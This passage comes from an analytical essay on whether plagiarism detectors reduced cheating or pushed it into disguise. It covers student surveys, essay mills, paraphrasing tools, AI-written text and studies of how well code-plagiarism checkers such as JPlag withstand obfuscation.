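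Inside Higher Ed also raised the possibility that students had found ways around the software over five years. Harrick said the company would find out about any method common enough to affect millions of submissions, and that instructors would complain about missed cases. Plagiarism Today's author, who discloses paid work for another product of Turnitin's parent company, likewise thinks tricks are rare and Turnitin stops them quickly. But instructors can complain only about plagiarism they notice. A student can also drop out of these statistics without hiding everything, by rewording enough of a copied essay to bring it from 60% matched to 40%.

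Results also depend on how much copying researchers count as plagiarism. Montgomery describes a comparison by a researcher named Ison, who ran Turnitin on writing from before and after the internet arrived. Overall plagiarism fell from 14.5% to 12.3%, but flagrant cases, such as whole copied paragraphs, became more common. Even the modest overall fall may partly reflect better disguise, since only the later writers could have been trying to evade Turnitin.

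### What students admit

Anonymous surveys do not rely on a detector. The longest series comes from Western Sydney University, which phased in Turnitin between 2007 and 2009. *Is plagiarism changing over time?* (Curtis and Vardanega, 2016) compared surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014. Students read seven short scenarios and said whether each was cheating and how often they had done something similar.

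| Admitted doing this at least once | 2004 | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven forms | 82.3% | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| Copying text without naming the source | 30.2% | 24.4% | 11.4% |
| Copying text and naming the source, but passing the words off as a paraphrase | 59.4% | 51.3% | 47.2% |
| Rewording a source without naming it | 60.8% | 45.4% | 34.0% |
| Handing in the same assignment for two courses | 28.1% | 28.6% | 20.0% |
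| Handing in work that someone else wrote for them | 3.1% | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The fourth row is the most useful for the dispute about evasion, because its scenario covers a student who rewords a source to get past Turnitin and still doesn't cite it. If the software had mainly led students to disguise their copying, that number should have gone up, but it fell by almost half. Curtis and Vardanega treat uncited rewording as something text-matching software detects, and take its decline as a sign that Turnitin helped. But such software detects rewording poorly, so the citation lessons introduced in the same period seem a likelier cause. Plain copying, which the software detects well, fell significantly only after 2009, when Turnitin was in wide use.

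The last row shows no shift towards bought or borrowed work, but Curtis and Vardanega analysed only 106 students in 2014, and 2.8% of them is three people. Contract cheating could have grown considerably without showing up in a sample that small.

The samples also differ in other ways. Men made up 58% of the students in 2004 and 19% in 2014, though Curtis and Vardanega found no difference between men's and women's answers. The 2009 sample included hardly any third-year students. Because the survey asks whether a student has ever plagiarised, and a younger group has had less time to do it, comparing 2004 with 2014 is safer than comparing either year with 2009.

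Students may also have become less willing to confess. Curtis and Vardanega assume that any reluctance stayed the same from one survey to the next, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Students' average rating of how serious these acts are rose from 2.20 to 2.68 on a three-point scale, and people who think an act is more serious may be less willing to admit it, even anonymously.

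The decline then stalled. In *Is plagiarism really on the rise?*, Curtis and Tremayne (2021) report that a much larger sample of 1,099 students in 2019 had plagiarism rates similar to those of 2014. In *Does AI mean more uni students are plagiarising their work?*, Curtis (2026) reports that 57% of students admitted to some form of plagiarism in 2024. He says the figure has fallen in every survey since 2004, which fits the earlier paper only if the change between 2014 and 2019 was too small to count as a trend.

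The kind of plagiarism has changed more clearly than the amount. Curtis reports that most plagiarism was accidental twenty years ago, and that most students who plagiarise now know they are doing it. This fits with years of teaching, which can prevent mistakes but has less effect on students who mean to cheat. It also suggests that another tutorial would achieve less today than Dee and Jacob's did in 2007.

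The 2024 survey added five other Australian universities and a question about AI. About 14% of students had copied text from AI without acknowledgement, but only 2% had plagiarised in that way alone, so AI seems mainly to have given existing plagiarists another source. Two of the six universities used AI detectors, and their students copied from AI about as often as students at the other four. This is only weak evidence that detectors don't deter copying, because a university with a bigger AI problem may be more likely to buy one.

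*More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that Turnitin found some AI use in 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026. This figure is very different from the survey's, but the two don't directly conflict, because the survey asked only about unacknowledged copying, and some universities and teachers allow AI for part of the work.

### Why a lower score can mean two things

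In the class of 1,000, honesty and disguise lowered the number of flagged papers by about the same amount. The general formula is:

share flagged = (dishonest share × true positive rate) + (honest share × false positive rate)

A university knows the left side of this equation and can estimate the false positive rate by reading flagged papers and sampling honest ones. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, the dishonest share and the true positive rate. If we assume for simplicity that honest papers never reach the 50% line, Turnitin's 39% fall could mean that there were 39% fewer heavy copiers, all as easy to catch as before. It could also mean that there were just as many heavy copiers but the true positive rate fell from 90% to 55%. Or copying could have fallen by a fifth while the true positive rate fell by about a quarter. More data of the same kind from other colleges would not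 help to choose between these explanations, because that would take a measure that still works when students disguise what they copied.

| Study | How the researchers measured plagiarism | Could disguise have lowered the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Youmans | Plagiarism-detection software | Yes |
| Croatian cohorts | Word matches with the four set articles | Yes |
| Turnitin's five-year figures | Its own similarity scores | Yes |
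| Dee and Jacob | Turnitin, then several human readers | Yes, but students had little reason to disguise |
| Qatar college | What teachers noticed | Yes, if it fooled the teacher |
| Tabach | Word matches with recorded chatbot replies | Yes, if writers reworded the replies |
| Curtis and Vardanega | Anonymous self-reports | No, if students answered truthfully |

Counts of disciplinary cases have the same weakness as similarity scores, since staff must first catch the student. Curtis and Vardanega mention a first-year psychology course in which cases fell over ten semesters from 2007 to 2011. Turnitin was in use throughout, so its arrival cannot explain the fall, and the researchers credited their teaching. But cases would also have fallen if students had become better at disguising plagiarism. Changes in record-keeping make the counts even less reliable. The Guardian's *Revealed* collected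 misconduct figures from 131 British universities, and more than 27% of them did not yet record AI misuse as a separate category in 2023-24.

Dee and Jacob's experiment comes closest to a held-out detector. The researchers ran Turnitin themselves on anonymised papers, and the students did not know about the study. Students had no reason to disguise copying unless they suspected a scan, as a few may have because they submitted their papers electronically. The fall in plagiarism is therefore much easier to believe than a fall in a class that had been preparing for Turnitin, particularly if students in that class could check a draft before handing it in.

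The tutorial taught students how to reword a source and how to cite it, and some may have remembered only the rewording. Turnitin would then have given them lower scores for work that was still plagiarised. The readers who checked students' papers for Dee and Jacob could have found such cases, but they did not read papers with a similarity score below 8, which is where a thoroughly reworded essay would usually fall.

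## How students and essay mills adapted

Thorough rewording is only one way to get unoriginal work past text-matching software. As universities adopted the software, attempts to defeat it multiplied, according to Plagiarism Today's *How Plagiarism Changed Over the Past 20 Years* (2025). Students made superficial changes to copied text, and later used software to reword or translate it. Others bought newly written essays. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many have had AI write the text, and some pay a service to make that text look human. These methods appeared in roughly this order, and the older ones are still used. Researchers have measured how some of them affect a similarity score and how many students admit to using others, but they have rarely measured both for the same method.

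### Changing the surface of copied text

The crudest disguises change the text the program reads but leave the copied words looking normal to a teacher. In *Can Students Trick Turnitin?*, a post on Turnitin's blog, Campbell mentions look-alike letters from other alphabets, hidden text and pictures of text. Campbell writes that Turnitin now flags such changes for the teacher, and that the tricks only work on a teacher who glances at the score without opening the report.

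Turnitin has an interest in reassuring its customers, and the post has no figures on how often students try these tricks or succeed. The claim is still plausible for the simplest tricks, because a program can normalise the text by converting every look-alike letter back to the ordinary one before it searches for matches.

According to Plagiarism Today, students mostly discussed rewording, and asked how much of a passage they had to change for it to stop being plagiarism. An uncited idea remains uncited in any wording, so the question makes more sense as one about a program that counts runs of matching words than as one about honesty.

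In the Western Sydney surveys, 38.3% of students in 2024 admitted to rewording a source without naming it, according to *A cópia ao alcance de todos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. That was far below the 2004 level but slightly above the 34.0% in 2014. The share who had named a source but passed off text copied from it as a paraphrase fell from 47.2% in 2014 to 38.8% in 2024. Some students may have moved from copying to rewording over that decade, but the 2014 sample was so small that both changes could be due to chance.

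### Automatic rewording and translation

Rogerson and McCarthy (2017), in *Using Internet based paraphrasing tools*, describe how they learned about these tools at the University of Wollongong in Australia. A student asked whether such tools were acceptable, because a member of the student's group had contributed text that made no sense. The group member had put a journal article through a free website to change the wording. This also explained why an earlier essay on employee performance reviews had mentioned "worker execution audits", which its author had not been able to account for.

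The two lecturers then took a 153-word paragraph from one of their own published articles and ran it through the first two tools that a web search returned. They submitted the original and both rewritten versions to Turnitin. The original scored 100% and both rewritten versions scored 0%. One tool had kept 77 of the original words and the other had kept 46, but these were mostly conjunctions and similar words, too scattered to form runs long enough to count as a match. The rewritten versions of a short reference list scored higher, at 72% and 47%, because the tools hardly changed long strings of numbers and web addresses.

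This is good evidence that a blind spot existed, but one paragraph and two tools are not enough to establish how large it was. The number of students who used it is also unknown, because Rogerson and McCarthy had come across a few cases by accident and would not have noticed a student whose rewritten text read well.

The output was often terrible. One tool turned "can have" into "camwood", and the other changed the surname Crisp in a reference to "Fresh". Chris Harrick of Turnitin told Inside Higher Ed that the company was working on the problem, but that instructors had little to worry about for now because such writing was easy to recognise. Detection therefore depended on instructors noticing the bad writing. Inside Higher Ed pointed out that machine learning could make the tools more fluent, which would leave instructors without that clue.

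Fluency makes a large difference to the earlier comparison, in which honest work took 20 hours and a penalty was as bad as losing 100. Suppose an automatic disguise takes one hour. If the result is so garbled that a teacher notices half the time, the student can expect to lose 1 + 50 = 51 hours and would do better to write the essay. If the result reads well and is noticed only one time in twenty, the expected loss is 1 + 5 = 6 hours, which is less than the 20 hours of honest work. The disguise takes an hour in both cases, so it only becomes attractive when the result is fluent enough that teachers rarely notice it.

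In Times Higher Education's *Online paraphrasing tools ‘facilitating plagiarism’* (2017), Rogerson also says that getting through one assessment with a paraphrasing tool encourages students to keep using it. This was her opinion, and she had not followed any students over time. The effect she describes resembles the way a reward makes a language model's successful responses more common.

Translation can hide copying even more completely, because the copied passage and its source may have no words in common. Goddiksen, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *The dark side of text-matching software*, note that the software cannot yet detect when students translate English sources into their own language. They suggest that students who know this may worry less about being checked. But their survey had no question about translation, so it doesn't show how many students do it.

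### Buying new text

Contract cheating avoids the matching problem altogether. *Eliminating the successor to plagiarism?* (Clarke and Lancaster, 2006) introduced the term. Clarke and Lancaster monitored RentACoder, a website where customers described programming jobs and programmers bid for them, and identified 12.3% of the requests as attempts to cheat on assignments.

Of the 236 cheaters Clarke and Lancaster identified, only 8.1% had posted a single request, and more than half had posted between two and seven. The two lecturers concluded that the cheating was becoming habitual. However, some of the repeat customers may not have been students, because the lecturers also found agencies that seemed to be passing on orders from their own student customers.

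Lancaster and Clarke called contract cheating the successor to plagiarism. *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites* (2007) noted that the usual checkers miss bought work because it is original. *Commercial Aspects Of Contract Cheating* reported that by 2013 they had collected 14,438 attempts to cheat, going back to March 2005. The collection shows that a sizeable trade existed, but it is less useful for measuring growth, since the total also depends on how many websites the researchers watched and for how long.

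Researchers have mostly estimated the share of students who buy work by asking students themselves. A systematic review published in 2018 combined 71 samples from 65 studies, covering 54,514 students and data from 1978 to 2016. Overall, 3.5% admitted to paying someone for an assignment. In the samples from 2014 onwards, the figure was 15.7%, which The Conversation reported under the headline *15% of students admit to buying essays*.

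The rise may partly reflect where the studies were done. Most of the larger studies came from North America, while the more recent ones, including those with the highest rates, came from elsewhere. Most samples also consisted of volunteers, and where a response rate could be estimated, about 6% of the students approached had taken part. More than half of the samples came from surveys that did not report telling students clearly that their answers were anonymous. The review suggested that people who had bought essays would be especially reluctant to answer, and that the true rates were therefore probably higher.

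Curtis, McNeill and colleagues (2021) tried to correct for this reluctance in *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*. They surveyed 4,098 students at six universities and six independent colleges in Australia, and compared ordinary survey instructions with Bayesian truth serum, a method that rewards truthful answers. As Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* explains, the method gives a high score to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A respondent therefore cannot earn a good score just by giving the respectable answer that everyone expects.

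With this incentive, 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting work they had bought. Curtis and colleagues estimate that 7.9% of students had done so, compared with about 2% in the highest earlier estimates from Australian surveys. Multiplying 2% by 2.46 gives only about 5%. The rest of the increase presumably comes from their formulas for estimating how many students still did not confess, so it depends more on assumptions than the 2.46 ratio does. They also estimate that 11.4% had obtained pre-written work from commercial file-sharing sites. A checker could catch some of that work, because another student may have already submitted it.

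Many students get help without using a business. ANZAM's *Contract Cheating A Circle of Paid and Unpaid Friends* (2019), from an association of management academics in Australia and New Zealand, summarises a survey in which about 6% of university students said they had outsourced work at least once, mainly to friends, family and other students. At independent colleges the share was 7%, and students there used paid professionals more often. A new essay by a friend or relative has no match in a checker's database, just like one from an essay mill, so figures for bought essays leave out much of the work that checkers cannot catch.

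### The checker as a selling point

Essay mills have used plagiarism software in their advertising. One mill's website offered a free Turnitin report that would supposedly ensure an A, according to Times Higher Education's *We'll write for you, plagiarism-free* (2021). Study International reported that in 2019 another mill promoted a paraphrasing tool as a way to beat plagiarism checkers. Campbell says mills also write most of the online advice on tricking Turnitin, to attract students who might later buy an essay.

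A clean plagiarism report is valuable to a mill because its customers have little other protection. A student who orders an essay cannot easily tell whether the writer knows the subject, or whether the mill has sold the same text to someone else. With a plagiarism checker, the student can quickly check for resold text. Students had a reason to do this because universities had made copied text risky, and the software made a mill's promise of new text more believable.

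The other promises were less reliable. In a 2014 British mystery-shopping exercise, none of the bought essays received the grade the buyer had asked for, according to The Conversation. Business Insider reported that Britain's advertising regulator had ruled against a company that claimed its service was risk-free for students. The company says it has sold more than 70,000 essays.

This is evidence that detection influenced what the mills sold. It doesn't show that detection increased their sales, since businesses advertise solutions to whatever worries their customers.

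### Did detection make the market grow?

If universities make copying riskier, some students who would have copied should start buying work instead. The timing fits, since Britain had a national Turnitin licence from 2002/3 and Clarke and Lancaster began collecting cases from RentACoder in 2005. But cheap online labour and online advertising were also spreading in those years. The trade is older than the software, since the earliest survey in the 2018 review dates from 1978, so detection can at most have enlarged it.

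The example of RentACoder suggests that cheap labour is important. Almost 88% of its requests were not identified as cheating, so students were using a market that existed mainly for other customers. A later analysis of 96 online essay providers found that they charged about $32 per 1,000 words, less than traditional essay mills. The 2018 review also cites a Nigerian survey in which 8.2% of students had bought work from a mill. Its author attributed this low figure partly to how few people there had the credit card needed to pay. Differences in payment systems could therefore affect how many students buy essays, even if universities used the same checkers.

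Risk may also matter. The review describes an experiment in which 90 British undergraduates said whether they would buy an essay under various conditions. Half said they would in at least one case, and students were more willing when a penalty was less likely. Students who respond to risk this way might well switch from copying to buying when a university introduces text-matching. But price and quality also affected the undergraduates' choices, so the experiment supports both explanations.

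The Western Sydney surveys come closest to a direct test. Between 2004 and 2014, plain copying fell by 19 percentage points, while the share of students who had handed in someone else's work stayed at about 3%. Curtis and Vardanega took this as an encouraging sign that students had not switched to a hard-to-detect form of cheating.

This is encouraging only as evidence against a large switch to handing in other people's work, because the survey could not have detected a small one. If half of the 19 points were students who had switched, the share handing in other people's work would have risen to about 12.5%, and we would expect 13 of the 106 students in the 2014 sample to admit it. Three did, so a shift that large is very unlikely if students answered truthfully. If only a tenth had switched, the share would have been 5%, which a sample this size could not distinguish from 3%.

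However, students do not answer truthfully about this. If they hid the new cheating as much as Curtis and colleagues found that students hid buying work, the larger shift would have raised the reported share to only about 7%. Three admissions would still be few, but not few enough to rule out that shift. The survey is therefore decent evidence against a mass move from copying to contract cheating, but poor evidence against a smaller one.

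In the 2018 review, reported contract cheating rose over the years, but so did the most common kind of cheating in each study, and the two trends did not differ significantly. If checkers had mainly pushed students from copying work to buying it, contract cheating should have risen faster than other kinds. The comparison is rough, though, because the most common kind varied between studies and was not always something a checker could detect.

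Students can also shift their copying to work that no one checks. A Danish school pupil told Goddiksen and colleagues that plagiarism was more common in assignments that did not go through the school's online system, which has built-in text-matching. This is one pupil's impression, but shifting to unchecked work is free, so it may be easier than using an essay mill, the form of displacement that worries universities most.

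Better data could separate the two explanations:

| What to compare | If detection drove the growth | If cheap labour and marketing drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Departments that introduced a checker in different years | Buying rises soon after each introduction | Buying rises in all departments at about the same time |
| The same students before and after a checker arrives | Former copiers start to buy | Most new buyers had not been copying |
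| Assignments that the checker covers and ones it does not | Buying rises mainly where there is a check | Buying rises in both |
| Periods when prices fall or advertising increases, with no change in checking | Little change | Buying rises |

Western Sydney's gradual introduction of Turnitin could have provided the first comparison if researchers had surveyed each department during it. Dated order records from the mills, sorted by university, would be better still, but the mills have little reason to release them. Universities also share little, and only four of the 38 public universities in Australia that The Guardian asked for plagiarism figures responded, according to *UNSW's rising academic misconduct*, an article in the student publication Noise at UNSW.

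Bans on advertising could help with the last comparison, because they change the marketing but not the checkers. Britain outlawed essay mills in 2022, a year after Australia, according to Marks in *How AI to human rewriter services are challenging academic integrity*, another post on Turnitin's blog. Marks says that the problem then simply moved, and that international students in Australia still get advertisements through private messages and email. A ban would be of little use for the comparison if it only changed where students see the advertisements.

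On the present evidence, cheap labour better explains most of the growth, because it also accounts for a market where most customers were not students. Detection probably added to demand, but nobody has measured by how much. The two could also reinforce each other, since a student who no longer dares to copy is more likely to buy an essay at $32 than at $200.

### Text written by AI

A chatbot can produce new text for almost nothing, so students can use one instead of copying or buying from an essay mill. The psychologist Roger Kreuz, quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP, thinks that pasting in a chatbot's answer is closer to ghostwriting than to plagiarism, because the student has not copied a single original. Text-matching software usually misses such text for the same reason, and universities responded with AI detectors, which estimate the likelihood that a machine wrote a passage.

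Curtis reports that 88% of the Western Sydney students who admitted in the 2024 survey to copying from AI knew it was plagiarism. Such copying has probably become more common since then. According to Jha, Turnitin found that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 were more than 80% AI-written, although some of those students may have had permission to use AI.

It is much harder to establish what happened to the essay mills. Marks says AI disrupted their business and they turned to editing AI text to look human. Turnitin's *How essay mills make it easy to buy an essay* says AI has made the mills more sophisticated, though it acknowledges that many commentators expected AI to put them out of business. The mills supposedly use AI to produce more text and to advertise lower prices and faster delivery.

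These accounts are compatible, since a mill could lose customers who only want a cheap essay and gain others who fear an AI detector. But Turnitin sells protection against the mills, so it benefits if universities see them as a growing threat. Neither post gives orders, prices or revenue, so we can't tell from them whether the mills earned more or less in 2025 and 2026. The 2024 survey suggests that AI had not ended ghostwriting by then. At least 1.3% of students admitted to handing in work that someone else had written for them, since that was the rate for the least common kind of plagiarism, copying another person's work without their knowledge. Some of them may have done it before chatbots were widely available.

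### Making AI text look human

Some rewriting services use software and others employ people. Marks says that text edited by a person is harder to recognise than text from a paraphrasing tool, but gives no measurements. Students can also rewrite text themselves. Duane (2026) found that they quickly get better at concealing unauthorised AI use with practice.

Turnitin has since added a feature that looks for the automatic tools, which it calls "AI bypassers". *Navigating AI misuse*, the post that announced the feature, describes their use as one of the fastest-growing forms of student misconduct but gives no figures for the growth. Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, wrote the post, and the company gains directly if universities accept the claim, since customers need a particular licence to get AI detection. The claim may still be true, because almost any use of a new product looks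 like fast growth at first.

The link between detection and demand is clearer for rewriting services than for essay mills. A bought essay saves the student the work of writing whether or not the university checks it. Some customers of a rewriting service may want better style, but it mainly sells a lower chance that a detector or a suspicious teacher will recognise AI text. Customers who did not fear being caught would have little reason to pay. A service can sell protection even against a detector that hardly works, as long as customers fear it.

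### How honest writers changed their work

Checkers also worry many honest students. In 2020, Goddiksen and colleagues surveyed 3,424 students in seven European countries and asked whether they had ever worried that an automatic check would lead to an accusation of plagiarism even though they had not plagiarised on purpose. The share who had was 47% among upper secondary students and 55% among bachelor students. About one in eight of all the students had worried many times.

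The figures ranged from about 30% of Hungarian bachelor students to 85% of Irish ones. They may be too high, because in most countries only 2% to 3% of the bachelor students contacted completed the survey, and those who had worried may have been more willing to respond. They could also be too low for students whose work is checked, since some who answered "no" may have attended schools that didn't check.

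Interviews with 36 students in Denmark, Hungary and Ireland suggest that students worry because they know the penalties are severe but have little idea how their institution uses the software. Some thought the program itself decided who had plagiarised. An Irish student remembered classmates asking why their scores were so high. The software had only matched the university's cover sheet.

Some students changed how they wrote. A Danish student put 80 to 90 footnotes in a 12-page assignment out of fear, despite suspecting that this was the wrong way to do it. For the same reason, an Irish student had cited a source after every sentence in the first year. Another noticed that Turnitin highlighted a reference he had used in an earlier assignment, and wondered whether using a source twice could get him into trouble. The University of Copenhagen's *Half of all students worry about plagiarism detection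 software* reports that students also avoided sources they had used before or reworded text unnecessarily. In it, Mads Goddiksen, the study's lead author, says that the worry matters less than the loss of attention to writing well and ethically.

The interviews don't show how common these habits are, because the researchers had not planned to ask about them, and the later survey did not cover them. None of the interviewees mentioned reading up on citation on their own, though one Hungarian student wanted a crash course and checked drafts with classmates and teachers. Goddiksen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 24 British postgraduates, more than half of whom had read up on citation after the software arrived. Those who feared a false accusation were not significantly more likely to have done so.

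These changes make similarity scores harder to interpret. In the invented class of 1,000 papers, the detector flagged 30 plagiarised papers and 29 honest ones. If anxious students reworded enough harmless phrases and quotations to bring the 29 down to 15, the number of flagged papers would fall from 59 to 45, a drop of about a quarter, even though all 33 plagiarists had carried on as before.

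## Which program-code checkers withstood disguise

Disguise is easier to study in program code than in essays. Researchers can automatically disguise student programs, then use a checker to compare each disguised copy with its original. They also use it to compare unrelated programs written for the same assignment. A good checker gives the disguised pairs much higher similarity scores than the unrelated pairs. These tests measure how well a disguise works, but not how many students would use it.

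The gap matters more than any single score because teachers usually work down a ranked list of suspicious pairs. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) avoid a fixed cut-off because no threshold suits every assignment, and researchers who choose one after seeing the scores can make their favourite method look better.

### How a program becomes a list of tokens

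MOSS and JPlag first parse a program, which means working out its grammatical structure. They then list its main structural elements in order as tokens, such as "loop start", "variable" and "assign". This list leaves out names, data types, values, comments and layout, so renaming every variable in a copied program does not change the tokens or the score.

The checkers then look for runs of tokens that two programs share. JPlag covers as much of one program as it can with runs from the other, while MOSS converts short runs into numerical fingerprints and compares a selection of them. Both need a minimum length because almost any two programs share short runs, such as a loop followed by a variable. As with text matching, someone can therefore disguise a program while leaving most of it unchanged, as long as the changes break every shared run before it reaches the minimum.

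Cheers, Lin and Smith (2021), in *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools*, tested 11 checkers on simulated student plagiarism, making progressively more changes throughout the programs. JPlag and the similar tool Plaggie held up best, but small structural changes throughout a program were a problem for the available tools. Checkers that compare graphs of how a program's statements depend on one another looked more promising. But comparing graphs is very slow, and a class of 500 students has 124,750 pairs of programs to compare.

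### The same program with a score of zero

Maisch and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a short program that prints the square roots of successive whole numbers, each increased by one. The altered version uses another type of loop and does the addition inside the print statement, but it prints the same numbers. The table lines up the tokens of the two versions. The token "apply" stands for a call to another function, such as the print function.

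| Original | Altered version |
|---|---|
| method start | method start |
| variable | variable |
| | variable |
| loop start | loop start |
| variable | variable |
| assign | apply |
| variable | |
| apply | apply |
| assign | assign |
| apply | assign |
| loop end | loop end |
| method end | method end |

Lined up like this, the versions share four runs of two tokens each. If the minimum length is three, none of the runs counts and the similarity is 0%. (Strictly, the minimum would have to be four, because both versions also contain the run "variable, loop start, variable".)

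Suppose the checker normalises both versions before comparing them. It converts every loop of the first type to the second. If a program stores a value and uses it only once, the checker moves the calculation to where the value is used. Both versions become the same six-line program, so the similarity returns to 100%. The checker normalises every submission, so the teacher doesn't have to know which programs are copies or whether they have been disguised.

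### Three repairs

A research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology developed three repairs for JPlag and ran most of the tests of them.

The first is token sequence normalisation. *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* gives the example of a program that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10, and a copy with an unused variable added and two lines swapped. Normalisation records which variables each statement reads and writes, and marks statements as critical if they affect more than the variables, as printing does. It removes any statement that doesn't influence a critical one as dead code, then puts the remaining statements in a fixed order wherever the order makes no difference. After these steps, the two programs match completely.

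This repair uses a graph to tidy each program separately and then compares ordinary lists of tokens, which avoids the slow step of comparing graphs. It added less than a second to the running time for 626 student programs.

The second repair, subsequence match merging, joins broken matches without changing the programs. Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues describe it in *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*. It looks for shared runs of tokens that follow each other in the same order in both programs, and merges them, ignoring the gap, if each run has at least two tokens and no more than about six unmatched tokens separate them.

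In their example, two programs of nine tokens each share three short runs. None reaches the minimum of four, so the similarity is 0%. Joining the first two runs gives a run of five and removes one unmatched token from the altered program, leaving nine tokens in one program and eight in the other:

similarity = (2 × 5) ÷ (9 + 8) = 58.8%

Joining the third run removes the last unmatched token and raises the similarity to 100%. The method works in any programming language and against any disguise that breaks up matches, but it can also join fragments that unrelated programs share by chance. Teachers have to switch it on, according to JPlag's list of options.

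The third repair, Nocte, normalises more of the program's structure. It builds a graph that combines the program's grammar, the order in which its parts run and the way data passes between them. It then applies each of 14 rules until that rule has nothing left to change. Some delete empty methods, some move code back to the only place that uses it, and one converts loops as in the square-root example. Nocte also removes dead code and sorts statements before it turns the graph back into tokens. Its rules are for Java, and other languages would need their own.

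Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025) proposed another method, which also matches tokens of similar types. They designed it particularly for programs that AI has disguised.

### Results by kind of disguise

The percentages below are median similarities between disguised copies and their originals, from Sağlam and Schmid. The ranges cover different assignments. In plain JPlag, unrelated programs had medians of 0% to 16%. The last column, from Maisch and colleagues, gives the gap between the medians for copies and for unrelated programs.

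| Disguise | Plain JPlag | With normalisation | With merging | Gap with Nocte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted code, Java | 5–20% | 97–100% | 22–58% | 80–99 points |
| Inserted code, C++ | 19% | 39–43% | 39–41% | not tested |
| Restructured code, Java | 14–35% | 13–34% | 25–43% | 76–92 points |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 20–67% | 15–69% | 23–84% | no clear separation |

Inserting code was the most effective disguise against plain JPlag. On one assignment, a tic-tac-toe game, copies disguised this way had a median similarity of 5.3% to their originals, below the 6.1% for unrelated programs. Normalisation reversed nearly all of this effect in Java. It helped much less in C++, although combining it with merging raised the medians to about 74%. The reason for the difference is unclear, because Sağlam and Schmid also used a different disguise tool for C++, which kept inserting code until JPlag's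 score fell below a target.

Normalisation did nothing against restructured code, as its designers expected, because restructuring need not leave dead code to remove. Merging roughly doubled the median on three of the four assignments. Nocte did far better, but the test favoured it because the disguise tool used only types of restructuring that Nocte has rules for, although the researchers built the tool and the rules separately, with different technology. The result is good evidence that the rules work, but it doesn't show how many of students' actual disguises they cover.

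GPT-4 disguised programs less reliably than the automatic tools did. Many of its rewritten programs still closely resembled the originals, and some did not work. For three programs of more than 300 lines, it produced no valid version in over 50 attempts. A student also could not tell whether the disguise had succeeded without knowing how similar the rest of the class's programs were.

But the repairs were of limited help when GPT-4 disguised a program well. On the tic-tac-toe assignment, a quarter of the copies still scored below 18% after merging, while a quarter of the unrelated pairs scored above 12%. On one C++ assignment, merging raised the median score from 19.7% to 22.9% for copies and from 9.9% to 12.6% for unrelated programs, so the gap hardly changed.

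Sağlam and Schmid call the improvement against GPT-4 significant, while Maisch and colleagues find that no method clearly separates copies from unrelated programs. Both can be true because merging raised the median copy's score on every assignment but still left many copies with scores in the same range as unrelated programs. Maisch and colleagues found that GPT-4 had introduced new types of loop, different algorithms and calls to ready-made functions. Nocte could be given more rules for loops, but they consider the other two changes beyond its scope.

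### The cost to honest students

Normalising or merging can also make unrelated programs look more alike. Sağlam and Schmid found that token sequence normalisation changed the median similarity of such programs by −1.2 to +0.3 percentage points, depending on the assignment. Merging raised it by 0.8 to 6.6 points. In earlier tests by Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues, the increase was usually 2 to 3 points but reached about 9 on an assignment with very short programs.

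Maisch and colleagues instead report Nocte's drawback as an effect size. The largest effect was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that every score with Nocte is higher than every score without it. Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen score with Nocte is higher than a randomly chosen score without it about 62% of the time. Maisch and colleagues class effects of this size as negligible to small.

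None of these figures is a false positive rate. A teacher mainly needs to know how many honest pairs appear near the top of the list, which a median doesn't show. The tic-tac-toe assignment alone gave nearly 200,000 pairs, so even a rare increase could put many honest students under suspicion.

The harm done by raising honest programs' scores also depends on which disguise the teacher is looking for. When normalisation returns copies to 97% similarity or more, the teacher can ignore every pair below 90%, so a few extra points for honest programs do no harm. To find GPT-4's better disguises, the teacher would have to investigate pairs at 20% or 30%, where the same few points could lead the teacher to investigate many more honest students.

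### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 used later models than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite 352 Java files without changing what the code did. They then compared short runs of instructions in the compiled programs. Compiling does some normalising by removing layout and comments.

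Most copies remained detectable. The average score was 0.86 for the OpenAI model and about 0.93 for the other two. A score of 1 would mean catching every copy and flagging no unrelated file. But Fedorov and colleagues chose the best threshold using the test files themselves, so the scores look better than they would on new files. They also left out rewritten files that did not compile, 10 to 54 per model.

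The unrelated files came from different projects, whereas honest students in a class all solve the same problem and so write more similar programs. Even without that difficulty, a score of 0.93 would be too low for a large class. It could mean catching 93% of copies and wrongly flagging 7% of unrelated pairs, which would produce about 8,700 false alarms among the 124,750 pairs in a class of 500. The method is better suited to a dispute about two particular pieces of software, which is closer to what Fedorov and colleagues intended.

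In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rewrite six entire open-source Python projects, keeping them in Python. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run tests and correct its own mistakes. A person pasted in fixed instructions and told the agent to continue when it stopped, but never edited the code.

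On the one project where the researchers compared different instructions, similarity depended heavily on how much the agent changed the design. The median JPlag similarity was 64% when models were told to keep the file layout and 22% when they were told to create a new architecture. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 64% to 8%. The pattern did not hold for every model, and each model had only one attempt per instruction. It could still help explain why Fedorov and colleagues, who asked for changes within single files, found copies easier to catch.

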